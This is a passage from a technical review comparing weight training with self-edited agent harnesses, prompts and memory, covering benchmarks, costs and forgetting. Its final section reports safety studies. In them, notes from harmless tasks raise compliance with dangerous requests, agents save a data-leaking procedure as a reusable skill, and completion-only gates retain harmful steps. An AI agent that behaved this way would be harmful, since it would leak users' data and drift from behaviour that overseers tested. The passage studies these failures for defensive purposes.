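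FST reached 43.7 percent on CodeIO and 22.9 percent on the hard HoVer tasks, two to three points above reinforcement learning alone. It also needed about half as many rollouts to match reinforcement learning's best score, even counting those that GEPA used. The prompts helped most when rewards were rare. On a graph path-finding task, reinforcement learning alone received almost no reward for about 250 steps. FST began to receive rewards around step 50, because the written feedback identified where each path had failed.

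Revising the prompt repeatedly is essential. When the researchers optimised it only once and then trained the weights with it in place, the model scored 41.5 percent on CodeIO, about the same as without the optimised prompt. By the end, training had taught the model whatever the prompt contained.

FST also leaves the model dependent on its evolved prompt. At one point in the CodeIO run, the FST-trained weights scored 43.1 percent with that prompt and 25.1 percent without it. The latter score was lower than the 38.1 percent that weights trained by reinforcement learning alone achieved without an evolved prompt.

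### Alternating between weights and harness code

Prompts are only one part of a harness. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, combined weight training with a search over harness code. They express an agent's average success as a function of its weights $\theta$ and its harness $h$:

$$J(\theta, h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\theta,h}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, \tau)\right]$$

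Here $x$ is a task drawn from the collection $\mathcal{P}$, and $\tau$ is the record of one attempt by the agent $\pi_{\theta,h}$. The reward $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Since $J$ depends on both parts together, the best harness for one set of weights may not be the best for another. WHALE therefore improves each part while holding the other fixed:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \text{ModelUpdate}(\theta_k; h_k), \qquad h_{k+1} = \text{HarnessSearch}(h_k; \theta_{k+1})$$

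In the weight phase, the model attempts each training task eight times and trains on its own successful attempts. In the harness phase, a coding agent rewrites the harness using Meta-Harness's method, and WHALE keeps the version that scores best on 256 tasks. The main experiments alternate between a weight phase of 0.6 of a pass through the training tasks and a harness phase of six rounds of search.

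Kim and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on factual questions with a search tool and on competition mathematics with Python, and the 4-billion-parameter version on chess puzzles. The "weights and prompts" row is their version of FST. It follows WHALE's procedure but can edit only the prompts, so comparing the two shows how much WHALE gains from editing the rest of the harness. Scores are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

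| What the method changes | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.29 | 0.42 | 19.82 |
| Weights only | 38.27 | 15.42 | 22.17 |
| Weights and prompts | 35.34 | 17.92 | 25.68 |
| Weights and harness (WHALE) | 48.34 | 24.79 | 29.83 |

Alternating between weight training and harness search beat either method alone by 7.67 to 24.38 points. On search questions, harness search matched the best result of weight training with less than 6 percent as many rollouts (30,720 instead of 530,432).

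Much of that efficiency comes from the limits of the harness that every method started with. It gave the model only two turns and returned a single passage of at most 200 tokens per search. A model that used its second turn for another search never got to answer. Harness search could allow up to 16 turns and return more passages, and the share of attempts that retrieved a passage containing the answer rose from 27 to 61 percent. Neither weight training nor prompt edits could remove these limits, which probably explains why the weights-and-prompts version did so badly there. A programmer could have removed them in minutes, so training the weights with a competent hand-written harness would have been a stronger baseline.

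In mathematics, the obstacle was the model's behaviour, because it ran out of room before finishing in 96 percent of attempts. The harness search included shorter limits and a step to recover the final answer, but only two of 480 test attempts succeeded. Weight training reduced the unfinished attempts to 31 percent, because the model was trained on successful attempts, which were short enough to finish. Once WHALE had updated the weights a little, harness search began to help. In WHALE's first search phase, 4,608 rollouts raised the share of attempts with a readable final answer by 3.5 points, whereas ten times as many rollouts without the weight update had raised it by only 0.6 points.

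Long phases worked less well. Training the weights fully and then searching for a harness gave 43.0 percent on search questions and 15.6 percent on mathematics. Shorter weight phases, with six rounds of search after each, did better than the main schedule (50.1 and 28.3 percent). Also cutting the search to two rounds made the run on mathematics unstable, apparently because WHALE adopted a harness that had scored well by luck and then trained the model to fit it.

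Two features of the experiment probably make these results look better than they are. Kim and colleagues chose each run's best version by its test score, which makes every number somewhat too high, and the mathematics test has only 60 problems. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote all the harness edits, so WHALE and the harness-only agent had help from a far stronger model, which the weights-only agent did not. The rollout counts leave out the computation Claude used.

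### Training the model that writes the harness

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, replaced the outside editor with a model that also learns. An "Engineer" writes the harness code and a "Solver" uses it to do the task. Both are Qwen3.5 models with about 9 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning trains them on the same outcome.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, joint training reached a success rate of 97.0 percent. Training only the Solver, with no learned harness, reached 89.5 percent, and training only the Engineer reached 80.5 percent. The paper labels the Engineer result "harness-only", which could mislead because the Engineer's weights change, so the result doesn't show what a frozen model can achieve by editing its workspace. A more useful control trained the Solver while a frozen Engineer wrote new harnesses. It scored 90.5 percent, only one percentage point above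 training the Solver alone.

A basic version of joint training scored 88.5 percent, slightly less than training the Solver alone. Four measures that coordinate the two models, such as giving the Solver extra rounds of training to adapt to the Engineer's code, added another 8.5 points. JoMoHa beat the researchers' own run of WHALE by 16.5 points on ALFWorld, but by only 2.4 points on an online-shopping benchmark and 2.7 on database tasks.

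Training the two models in long alternating phases failed badly. Success rose from 83.0 to 90.5 percent, then fell to 31.5 over the next three stages. To find out why, Wu, Lan and colleagues tested an earlier and a later Solver with the same saved harness:

| Solver | No learned harness | Saved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% |

The later Solver had lost 34.5 points even without the harness. The harness lowered its score by another 17 points, compared with 4 for the earlier Solver. In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness looked up the last action under the wrong name in its records, so it did not register that the sponge was already clean and kept prompting the Solver to find and clean it. The earlier Solver succeeded anyway, but the later one ran out of turns. An operator who updates a model should therefore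 retest the old workspace with it, since code that did little harm with the old model may do more with the new one.

*Beyond Weight Updates* (Chen, 2026) compared the same options on programming and office work with a 30-billion-parameter model, using GEPA to edit the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 31 percent to 52 with trained weights, 48 with an edited harness and 61 with both. The edited harness did slightly better than trained weights on office tasks (51 percent against 49) but much worse on command-line tasks (46 against 55). These results fit WHALE's, but they are weak evidence because they come from one independent researcher who gives only rounded figures. The combined agent's reported median of 2.3 million tokens per task is also exactly the sum of the figures for the other two agents, which would be an unlikely coincidence if all three were measured.

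### Small trained controllers

An operator who can't change the main model can still train a smaller one to work with it. In *GRPO-Trained Memory Policies for Few-Shot Function Calling*, Florez trained a 200-million-parameter controller to manage the memory of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The controller reads a few demonstrations of a new tool, selects what to store about it, and later selects which entries to pass to the main model. It can also record how a tool tends to fail.

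With five demonstrations, this agent did better than full fine-tuning of the same Llama model. The agent had 40 times fewer parameters to train and used ten times fewer tokens when answering. Also updating the main model's weights improved results on tasks similar to the training data but made the agent worse at learning new tools from a few examples.

Five demonstrations are very few for fine-tuning, and the controller had learned how to store and retrieve tool descriptions before using the new tools. The result is good evidence for training a reusable memory manager when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show which method would work better with thousands of examples.

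The same approach can work with proprietary models. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) used GRPO to train Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The cost of each later use

Rollouts measure the cost of learning, but text also costs something whenever the agent uses it. The model has to process the stored text in every call that includes it, whereas trained weights add nothing to the length of the input. Suppose training costs $F_w$ and editing costs $F_s$. If the edited text adds $k$ tokens to each call at a price of $p$ per token, training is cheaper once the number of calls $n$ satisfies

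$$n \cdot k \cdot p > F_w - F_s$$

Two of the studies suggest realistic values. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt from 358 to 1,599 tokens and raised scores on two parts of a tool-use benchmark by 1.5 and 2.8 points. Chen puts the weight training at about 800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and the harness search at none. If an hour costs $2, a million input tokens cost $1 and the editing is almost free, training costs $1,600 and the longer prompt adds about an eighth of a cent per call. Training then pays for itself after about 1.3 million calls. An agent that makes 50 calls per task would get there after 26,000 tasks, which might take a large company a day and a small team several years.

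Discounts for repeated text would move that point further away, and growing workspaces bring it closer. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after a second, mostly by adding lessons about particular tasks. Retrieval limits this growth by loading only part of the workspace, and a stored program can run without the model reading its code.

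A longer prompt can lower the total cost if it shortens the answers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a GEPA prompt instructed a DeepSeek model to give only the final answer after its reasoning. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, the average output fell from 1,104 to 727 tokens, and responses took 30 percent less time. This was a single optimisation run, and another might produce a prompt that saves less.

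Operators with access to the weights could also train the model to behave without a prompt as it does with one, so that it doesn't have to reread the prompt each time. So far this transfers only part of the benefit. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a model trained this way did better than one that only had the prompt, but clearly worse than full FST. *P^2O* (2026) found that prompts written by a stronger model scored higher during the search (24.4 versus 16.2 percent on hard problems) but were less useful for training. They led the smaller model to reason in ways it couldn't yet manage without them, so training transferred only a fraction of the gain to its weights.

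### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and there is good reason to doubt that the results carry over to the most capable models. Small models gained a lot from learning to finish their answers or use the required format. Frontier models almost always do these things already, so they would gain less from either method on such tasks.

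Stronger models also tend to follow written instructions more reliably, which should favour workspaces. In the mathematics experiments with FST, the starting model followed instructions poorly, and nearly all of the improvement came from training its weights (20.0 to 47.2 percent).

Results also depend on which model edits the harness. A 2-billion-parameter model can benefit from code written by Claude Opus 4.7, but there is no much stronger model to write a harness for a frontier model. A strong editor doesn't guarantee good edits, however. Wu, Lan and colleagues list results for six large models, including GPT-5.5, that edited a harness for the frozen 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model's success rate on ALFWorld was 40.6 percent before the edits and between 35.4 and 45.0 percent after them, depending on the editor.

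The best evidence on scale comes from testing FST with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the hard HoVer tasks. The estimated ceiling was 22.3 percent for FST and 19.9 percent for reinforcement learning alone. This 2.4-point advantage is close to the 2.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model on the same schedule, so the benefit of combining text and weights had not shrunk at the larger size. For proprietary models, the evidence covers only changes to text. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 12.2 points, but Agrawal and colleagues did not train that model's weights. There appears to be no public comparison of weight training, workspace editing and both on a frontier model, and for closed models only the developers could run a full one.

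## Long task streams and what agents forget

An agent that works for months handles many kinds of tasks, and a lesson from one kind can hurt its performance on another. A frozen model avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when new training changes the weights. But the agent can still overwrite a useful rule or retrieve the wrong note, and both happen in tests on long streams of tasks.

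### Forgetting in the weights

A network uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose it has learned task A and now trains on task B. Each step changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that reduces the loss on B:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The formula doesn't include the loss on A, so the update can increase it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the old knowledge as destroyed, which may be too strong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work by Kotha and colleagues in which fine-tuning skewed a model's inference about which task it was doing but left the underlying ability in place.

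*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured forgetting in BERT-base, a small language model, by training it on several language tasks in sequence. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points when training changed all the weights, but by only 0.6 points when it changed an adapter. The fully trained model nonetheless had the higher average accuracy at the end (64.5 percent against 59.5), because the adapter reduced learning of the new tasks as well as forgetting of the old ones.

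How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitating examples. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) similarly reports that robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but the forgetting came back when the researchers switched to imitation. An operator who can train the weights therefore has ways to limit forgetting, and a workspace should be compared with those too.

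### Four streams for one frozen model

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of editing an agent's workspace on tasks that changed over time. ReasoningBank supplied the most similar stored note, GEPA rewrote a strategy section in the system prompt, and Meta-Harness could edit the prompt, memory files, skills and control code. All three ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The only feedback they received was whether each task had succeeded, which is less information than the written feedback GEPA received in its original experiments.

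Each stream consisted of blocks of 50 training tasks of one kind. The agents weren't told when a new block began.

| Stream | What changes | Order of the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The database to query | Formula 1, a programming community, thrombosis patients |
| Workflow | Whether the agent should ask questions | Requests with missing details, complete requests |
| Domain | The whole environment | Simulated science experiments, complete requests, Formula 1 database |
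| Compound | All of these in turn | Programming database, Formula 1 database, requests with missing details, complete requests |

After every block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, with eight attempts at each. Let $A[t,k]$ be the accuracy on kind $k$ after $t$ training tasks, and let $B_k$ be the accuracy of the unedited harness. The block for kind $k$ begins after task $\sigma_k$ and ends at task $\tau_k$, and the stream ends at task $T$. Plasticity is what the agent gains on a kind of task by the end of its own block:

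$$P_k = A[\tau_k, k] - B_k$$

Interference is the average drop below the starting accuracy at the $M_k$ tests before that block begins:

$$I_k = \frac{1}{M_k} \sum_{0 < t \leq \sigma_k} \max(0,\, B_k - A[t,k])$$

Forgetting is the drop between the end of the block and the end of the stream:

$$F_k = \max(0,\, A[\tau_k, k] - A[T, k])$$

Stability combines the two losses, averaged over all $K$ kinds of task, so zero is the best possible score:

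$$S = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (I_k + F_k)$$

In the compound stream, GEPA's edits for databases lowered accuracy on requests with missing details by an average of 6.1 points before training on those requests began (interference). That training then raised accuracy to 14.0 points above its starting level (plasticity). By the end of the stream, accuracy was 12.0 points above that level, so forgetting was 2.0. Interference and forgetting together make stability −8.1.

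The next table averages the results over the four streams, in percentage points.

| Method | Final gain | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +3.7 | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| ReasoningBank | +2.5 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Meta-Harness | +1.4 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

GEPA forgot the most but finished ahead because it had learned the most. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. GEPA and ReasoningBank fit this pattern, but Meta-Harness did slightly worse than ReasoningBank on both measures. Some of the link between learning and forgetting is also arithmetic, since an agent that has gained 15 points has more to lose than one that has gained two.

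Small differences in these figures may be due to chance. The unedited harness, which never changed, scored between 77.1 and 79.2 percent on complete requests, depending on the stream. The stability formula counts drops but not rises, so random variation can only lower the score. The gains also depended on the stream. When only the database changed, GEPA finished 1.7 points below the unedited harness and Meta-Harness 1.5 below, while ReasoningBank finished 0.3 above it.

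### How GEPA unlearned to ask

The workflow stream produced the clearest case of forgetting. If a user asks an agent to book a flight without giving a date, the agent should ask for one. In tasks like this, the unedited agent usually guessed and called a tool, and it asked for the missing information in only about 4 to 6 percent of episodes. After 50 such training tasks, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to ask instead of calling a tool. The agent then asked in 29.8 percent of episodes, and accuracy rose by 15.5 points.

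In the next block, every request was complete and the benchmark penalised unnecessary questions. GEPA rewrote the prompt to favour immediate action. When the researchers tested the agent on incomplete requests again, it asked questions in only 11.2 percent of episodes, and its accuracy had fallen by 13.0 points, erasing almost all of the earlier gain. Accuracy on complete requests had risen by 6.5 points.

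Meta-Harness made the same mistake in the compound stream. It had written the rule about missing details into its prompt, memory and skill files, but these copies didn't protect the rule because a single later edit replaced the text in all three. The share of episodes in which the agent asked for clarification fell from 60.8 to 8.5 percent.

A single rule, "Ask if a required detail is missing, otherwise act", would suit both kinds of request. But incomplete requests never returned during training, so the agent had no new failures from which to learn that the old rule still mattered. A regression set with some of the earlier requests would probably have exposed the loss before the new prompt took effect.

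GEPA also lost lessons by shortening them. In the compound stream, it condensed seven sections about databases from 3,386 characters into one section of 1,034, and a 4-point gain on the Formula 1 database disappeared. But the amount of text is a poor guide to what an agent has kept. Rules from the programming-database block shrank from 100 to 14.7 percent of the same prompt, yet accuracy on that database fell only one point from its peak. In the domain stream, where the tasks had little in common, GEPA added new sections, kept the old ones word for word, and forgot nothing.

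A rule can also hurt performance on tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. After the two database blocks, GEPA's prompt required the agent to explore the available data and test its work before answering. When a request was incomplete, the agent tended to look things up instead of asking the user, and accuracy was 6.8 points below that of the unedited harness. Meta-Harness had written similar instructions, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

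In weight training, a standard remedy for forgetting is to mix old tasks with new ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this by shuffling the four kinds of task in the compound stream. ReasoningBank's final gain hardly changed (2.8 to 2.3 points), and Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9, but GEPA's fell from 5.8 to 0.9 because its rules for different tasks competed for space in the prompt throughout the stream. Mixing keeps giving the agent feedback on every kind of task, but it doesn't give each kind a separate place for its rules.

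### When similar requests need opposite procedures

ReasoningBank avoids part of this problem because a new note doesn't replace an old one. In the domain stream, once the agent had trained on an environment, it never retrieved a note from a different one when working there, and it forgot nothing. Before that training, every note it retrieved came from another kind of task, because this version always supplied the nearest match, however distant.

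A minimum similarity score could block many of these irrelevant notes, but it wouldn't help with the two kinds of request in the workflow stream, because they concern the same tools and use almost the same wording. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, incomplete requests scored an average of 0.837 with the closest note from an incomplete request and 0.840 with the closest note from a complete one. By the end of the stream, the agent retrieved a note from the wrong group in 52 percent of episodes with incomplete requests and 46 percent of those with complete requests, about as often as if it had picked the group at random.

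Chen, Huang and colleagues call this retrieval collision. In the workflow stream, the gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 to 4.5 points after the second block, even though the notes that produced it were still in the store. The compound stream had the same 52 percent rate of wrong notes, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, perhaps because the notes had helped less (5.0 points). The agent needs to select notes by whether the request is complete, which it can't tell from similarity of wording. Wu and colleagues' phone agents likewise needed notes selected by the state of the app.

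Old notes can also prevent an agent from adopting a new fact. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, gave an agent travel-planning tasks in which a user's preference had changed. They kept the question and the updated memory the same and added as many as eight other memories. Neutral or unrelated additions made little difference. Repeating the old preference, or adding memories that conflicted with the new one, made the agent much less likely to follow the update. Sometimes the search missed the updated memory, and sometimes the agent read it but followed another. These results suggest that repetition and contradiction make a store unreliable more than size alone does.

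### Stability through rejected edits

Meta-Harness's validation gate tested each edit on tasks from the current block. In the topic and workflow streams, the gate rejected at least half of the proposed edits, and stability was close to perfect, at −0.3 and −0.5. When the researchers removed the gate and accepted the best candidate each time, stability fell to −3.1 and −5.5.

The gate achieved this mostly by leaving the workspace unchanged. It had no tasks from earlier blocks, so it couldn't test whether an edit would hurt performance on them. In the compound stream, it accepted the edit that erased the rule about asking for missing details, and accuracy on requests with missing details fell by 10.2 points. The gate also didn't guarantee progress on the current task. In the topic stream, Meta-Harness's plasticity was −2.0, so the edits that passed validation had on average made the agent slightly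 worse on new tasks of the same kind. A gate that also tested each edit on saved tasks from earlier blocks would address the first weakness, but it would need more rollouts as the stream grew longer.

### The Continual Learning Exam

The drifting streams use short tasks and at most 200 training examples. The *Continual Learning Exam* is more realistic. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels with one assignment each, making 600 assignments in total, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next.

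In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first lists the later bug fixes that affect the chip. It then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design and retests it, checks the patched design for security, and writes a notice for customers about the remaining bugs. An agent that has kept good records from the first level should find the later levels easier.

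The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The model weights stayed fixed, and each agent worked through all 120 ladders in the same order, carrying its memories and skills from one ladder to the next. In one complete run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In another, it could try once more after a failed submission, with feedback that named the broad category of the problem.

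The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of the levels with one submission and 47.7 percent with two. With two submissions, it finished 28 of the 120 ladders. Across the 17 combinations, feedback and a second submission added a median of 5.3 points. The largest gain was 13.2 points, for Claude Code with Sonnet 5, and one combination lost 1.3 points. An extra chance can't turn a pass into a failure, so that loss was possible only because the two figures come from separate runs.

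These scores are hard to interpret as measures of learning. Because a failure ends the ladder, an agent that never learned anything could produce a similar total. If it had a 76 percent chance of passing any level it reached, its expected completion rate would be

$$\frac{0.76 + 0.76^2 + 0.76^3 + 0.76^4 + 0.76^5}{5} \approx 47\%$$

and it would finish about a quarter of the ladders. The median pass rate among agents that had reached a level did rise along the ladder, from 55 percent at the second level to 80 percent at the fifth. But only the ladders on which an agent was already doing well contribute to the later figures, so the rise doesn't show that experience helped.

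Grading adds some uncertainty. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.9 percent of individual requirements, but a submission has to meet all of a level's requirements, about 27 on average. A single grading mistake can fail good work and keep the agent from reaching later levels.

None of the reported runs cleared the agent's memory between ladders. The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the harness before each ladder. Without that run, we can't separate what Opus 5 could already do from whatever it learned along the way in its 47.7 percent score. The 5.3-point gain likewise combines the effects of feedback, a second attempt and any lessons the agent kept. Even the large difference between two harnesses on the same six models (28.2 percent for Hermes-Agent and 16.8 for OpenClaw) could come from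 better tools instead of better memory.

### Runs that clear the memory

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, included the missing comparison. They ran each agent once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. If $\bar{r}^{\,\text{sf}}$ and $\bar{r}^{\,\text{sl}}$ are the average rewards with and without that experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the normalised gain is

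$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{sf}} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{sl}}}$$

The benchmark covers six fields and rewards agents for discovering facts they could not have learned in training. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and halfway through, a migration changes some of the names. An agent that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has achieved 25 percent of the available improvement.

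Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the largest gain, 25.4 percent, with its full history in the context window. It gained 18.2 percent with a notepad that it maintained itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent with its full history, 20.2 percent with the memory system Mem0, 8.6 percent with ACE and 7.8 percent with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, though Mem0 matched it on this measure with GPT-5.4. Their sequences contain only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything in context. Huang and colleagues found that a full history lost its advantage when the history became too long.

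Notes did have an advantage immediately after the environment changed. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after a change separately from the gain on later problems, once the agent had received feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain on the first problem, so it had carried over more information that was still useful. Agents with their full history adapted faster afterwards.

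Experience may also save time without improving the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their session and files led reset agents by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Part of the early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner, which two of the agents did by about nine minutes. The time saved is useful to an operator who pays by the hour.

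A reset run clears an agent's conversation history and the state of its tools as well as its memory, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a persistent agent may benefit from any of these. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares three conditions. "Reset" clears everything before each task, "Frozen" keeps earlier files and context but turns off deliberate updates after each task, and "Evolving" allows those updates if the harness supports them.

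Keeping earlier material helped most when later tasks depended on it. With GPT-6.1 Terra, all five agents scored 5 to 36 points higher under Frozen than under Reset on tasks that required facts and rules from earlier in the stream. On tasks that tested skills such as programming and data analysis, three of the five agents' scores differed by less than half a point between the two conditions.

The benefit of the updates themselves is much less certain. DeepSeek Harness had no way to learn after a task, so it should have scored the same under Frozen and Evolving, but it scored 5.0 points higher under Evolving on the knowledge tasks and 7.7 points higher on the skill tasks. Differences of that size evidently arise without any learning, perhaps because the runs used different software versions and budgets. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe their results as observations, not controlled estimates.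 A few effects were larger. With GPT-6.1 Terra, updates raised Prime Agent's score on the knowledge tasks by 23.0 points, with gains in 19 of 20 streams, but its score on the skill tasks fell by 0.6 points.

Retries also raised scores in this benchmark, where agents could resubmit failed work up to twice before any deliberate update. The pass rate rose by 6.7 points with one model and 6.0 with another. The median gain in the *Continual Learning Exam* was similar, at 5.3 points, so most of it could come from agents correcting their current work, even if they carried nothing forward.

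## Safety tests of agents that rewrite their own workspace

The features that make a workspace easy to maintain also make it easier to oversee. A person can read an edit before the agent uses it, compare it with the previous version, trace it to a session, undo it, or limit it to one user. Zhou and colleagues list inspectability as a defining feature of knowledge that developers move out of the model. Fine-tuning is harder to oversee because an operator can reload an old checkpoint but can't read what the model learned between checkpoints.

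Reading every edit soon becomes impractical, though. Suppose an agent finishes 100 tasks a day and writes two notes after each. A reviewer who spends one minute per note needs three hours and twenty minutes a day for that agent alone, not counting the time to check how new notes combine with old ones.

In safety tests at release, a developer tests $(\theta, s_0)$, the model's weights and starting workspace. After $n$ updates to the workspace, users are dealing with $(\theta, s_n)$, which may never have been tested.

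### Notes from harmless work

A reviewer who reads every note may still be unable to predict how the notes will affect an agent's behavior. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them dangerous requests. On all three safety benchmarks, all seven frozen models carried out more of these requests with notes prepared in advance than without notes.

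The researchers also tested ReasoningBank, which adds notes as the agent works. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, they replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of dangerous web requests that agents carried out.

| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
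| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes therefore mattered as well as their length. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these notes described how to do a task and gave no guidance on when to refuse. A note about opening a container and putting something in it looks harmless, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject it.

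In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Those agents had previously failed at the dangerous request by accident, so the notes made them more competent rather than less cautious, but the result is just as harmful.

Unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. A single test at release would have missed this increase. Storing notes about refusals reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents then also refused harmless requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported that safety declined as agents accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused their own tools.

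### Harmful procedures saved as skills

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out a harmful request and save the procedure as a skill. Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a setup script that also sends private settings to an outside address, and has the agent save the procedure as the team's standard. When someone in a new session asks only for an ordinary setup script, the agent loads the skill and leaks the settings again.

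For this to happen, the agent has to write the unsafe step into a skill, load the skill in a later task and follow it. Mao and colleagues recorded each of these three stages separately. They built 25 episodes of 21 tasks each, for a total of 525 tasks. In each episode, the agent alternates between three harmful tasks and three related harmless ones until it has done nine of each, then does three more harmless tasks in a new session. The self-improvement method normally updates the skills after every three tasks. Only the skill library carries over from one task to the next, so any lasting change in behaviour has to come from the skills.

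The researchers tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. They combined each agent with five self-improvement methods and also tested the method built into Hermes, which made 21 combinations. The methods differ in what they learn from:

| Method | When it updates the skills |
|---|---|
| EvoSkill | After tasks the agent failed |
| SkillsVote | After tasks the agent completed |
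| SkillOpt | When an edit raises the score on replayed tasks |
| AutoSkill | After any task, whatever the outcome |
| SkillClaw | After any task, whatever the outcome |
| Hermes's own | After any uninterrupted turn that ends in a response |

Judge models scored how often agents completed harmless and harmful tasks, how unsafe each skill was, how often agents loaded unsafe skills in the new session, and how often they then caused harm. On a sample of 450 attempts, the judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 93 percent of the time.

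All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Agents that kept their original library caused almost no harm. With EvoSkill, every agent caused harm in 25 to 31 percent of tasks in the new session. With AutoSkill, the rate ranged from 15 percent on OpenClaw to 29 percent on Codex, and with SkillOpt, it was zero on all four agents.

An operator who looked only at completed work could easily miss the problem. During the learning tasks, self-improvement raised the completion rate on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and success at harmful tasks in 17. In 12 of the 15 combinations where the agent caused harm in the new session, it also completed more of its legitimate work there than it did without learning.

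When the researchers replaced the harmful learning tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' results, because they gave agents dangerous requests, whereas the new session contains only ordinary ones. Notes from harmless work seem to make agents more willing to carry out a dangerous request, but the notes rarely lead to harm when the request is ordinary.

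These percentages are not forecasts for ordinary use. Half of the learning tasks were harmful, all agents ran on the same model, and the researchers built the episodes around patterns that an automated search had already shown could cause this failure.

In a further experiment with two combinations, the harm rate rose from 16.0 percent with no harmful tasks to 35.3 percent after three and 41.3 percent after nine, so the first three harmful tasks caused most of the increase. The 16.0 percent starting rate is puzzling because the same two combinations had rates of only 2.7 and 5.3 percent when they learned from harmless tasks alone, so the pattern is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

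### How a completion gate keeps a harmful step

SkillOpt's validation gate depends only on the completion score. If $J(s)$ is that score with skill $s$, the gate accepts a new version $s'$ when

$$J(s') > J(s)$$

This rule doesn't take harm into account. In the experiment, completing a harmful request counted as success, much as it would if the user who made the request rated the work. SkillOpt's gate could therefore accept an edit because it made the agent better at doing harm. SkillsVote treated the completed harmful tasks as good examples. EvoSkill, which learns from failures, treated a refusal as a mistake to fix. With EvoSkill, Claude Code's success rate on harmful tasks rose from 56.0 to 80.4 percent.

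The rule also makes a harmful step hard to remove. Suppose a skill has four steps that the task needs and one that leaks data. Deleting the leaking step makes the skill safer but leaves the completion score unchanged, so the gate rejects the new version because it requires a strictly higher score.

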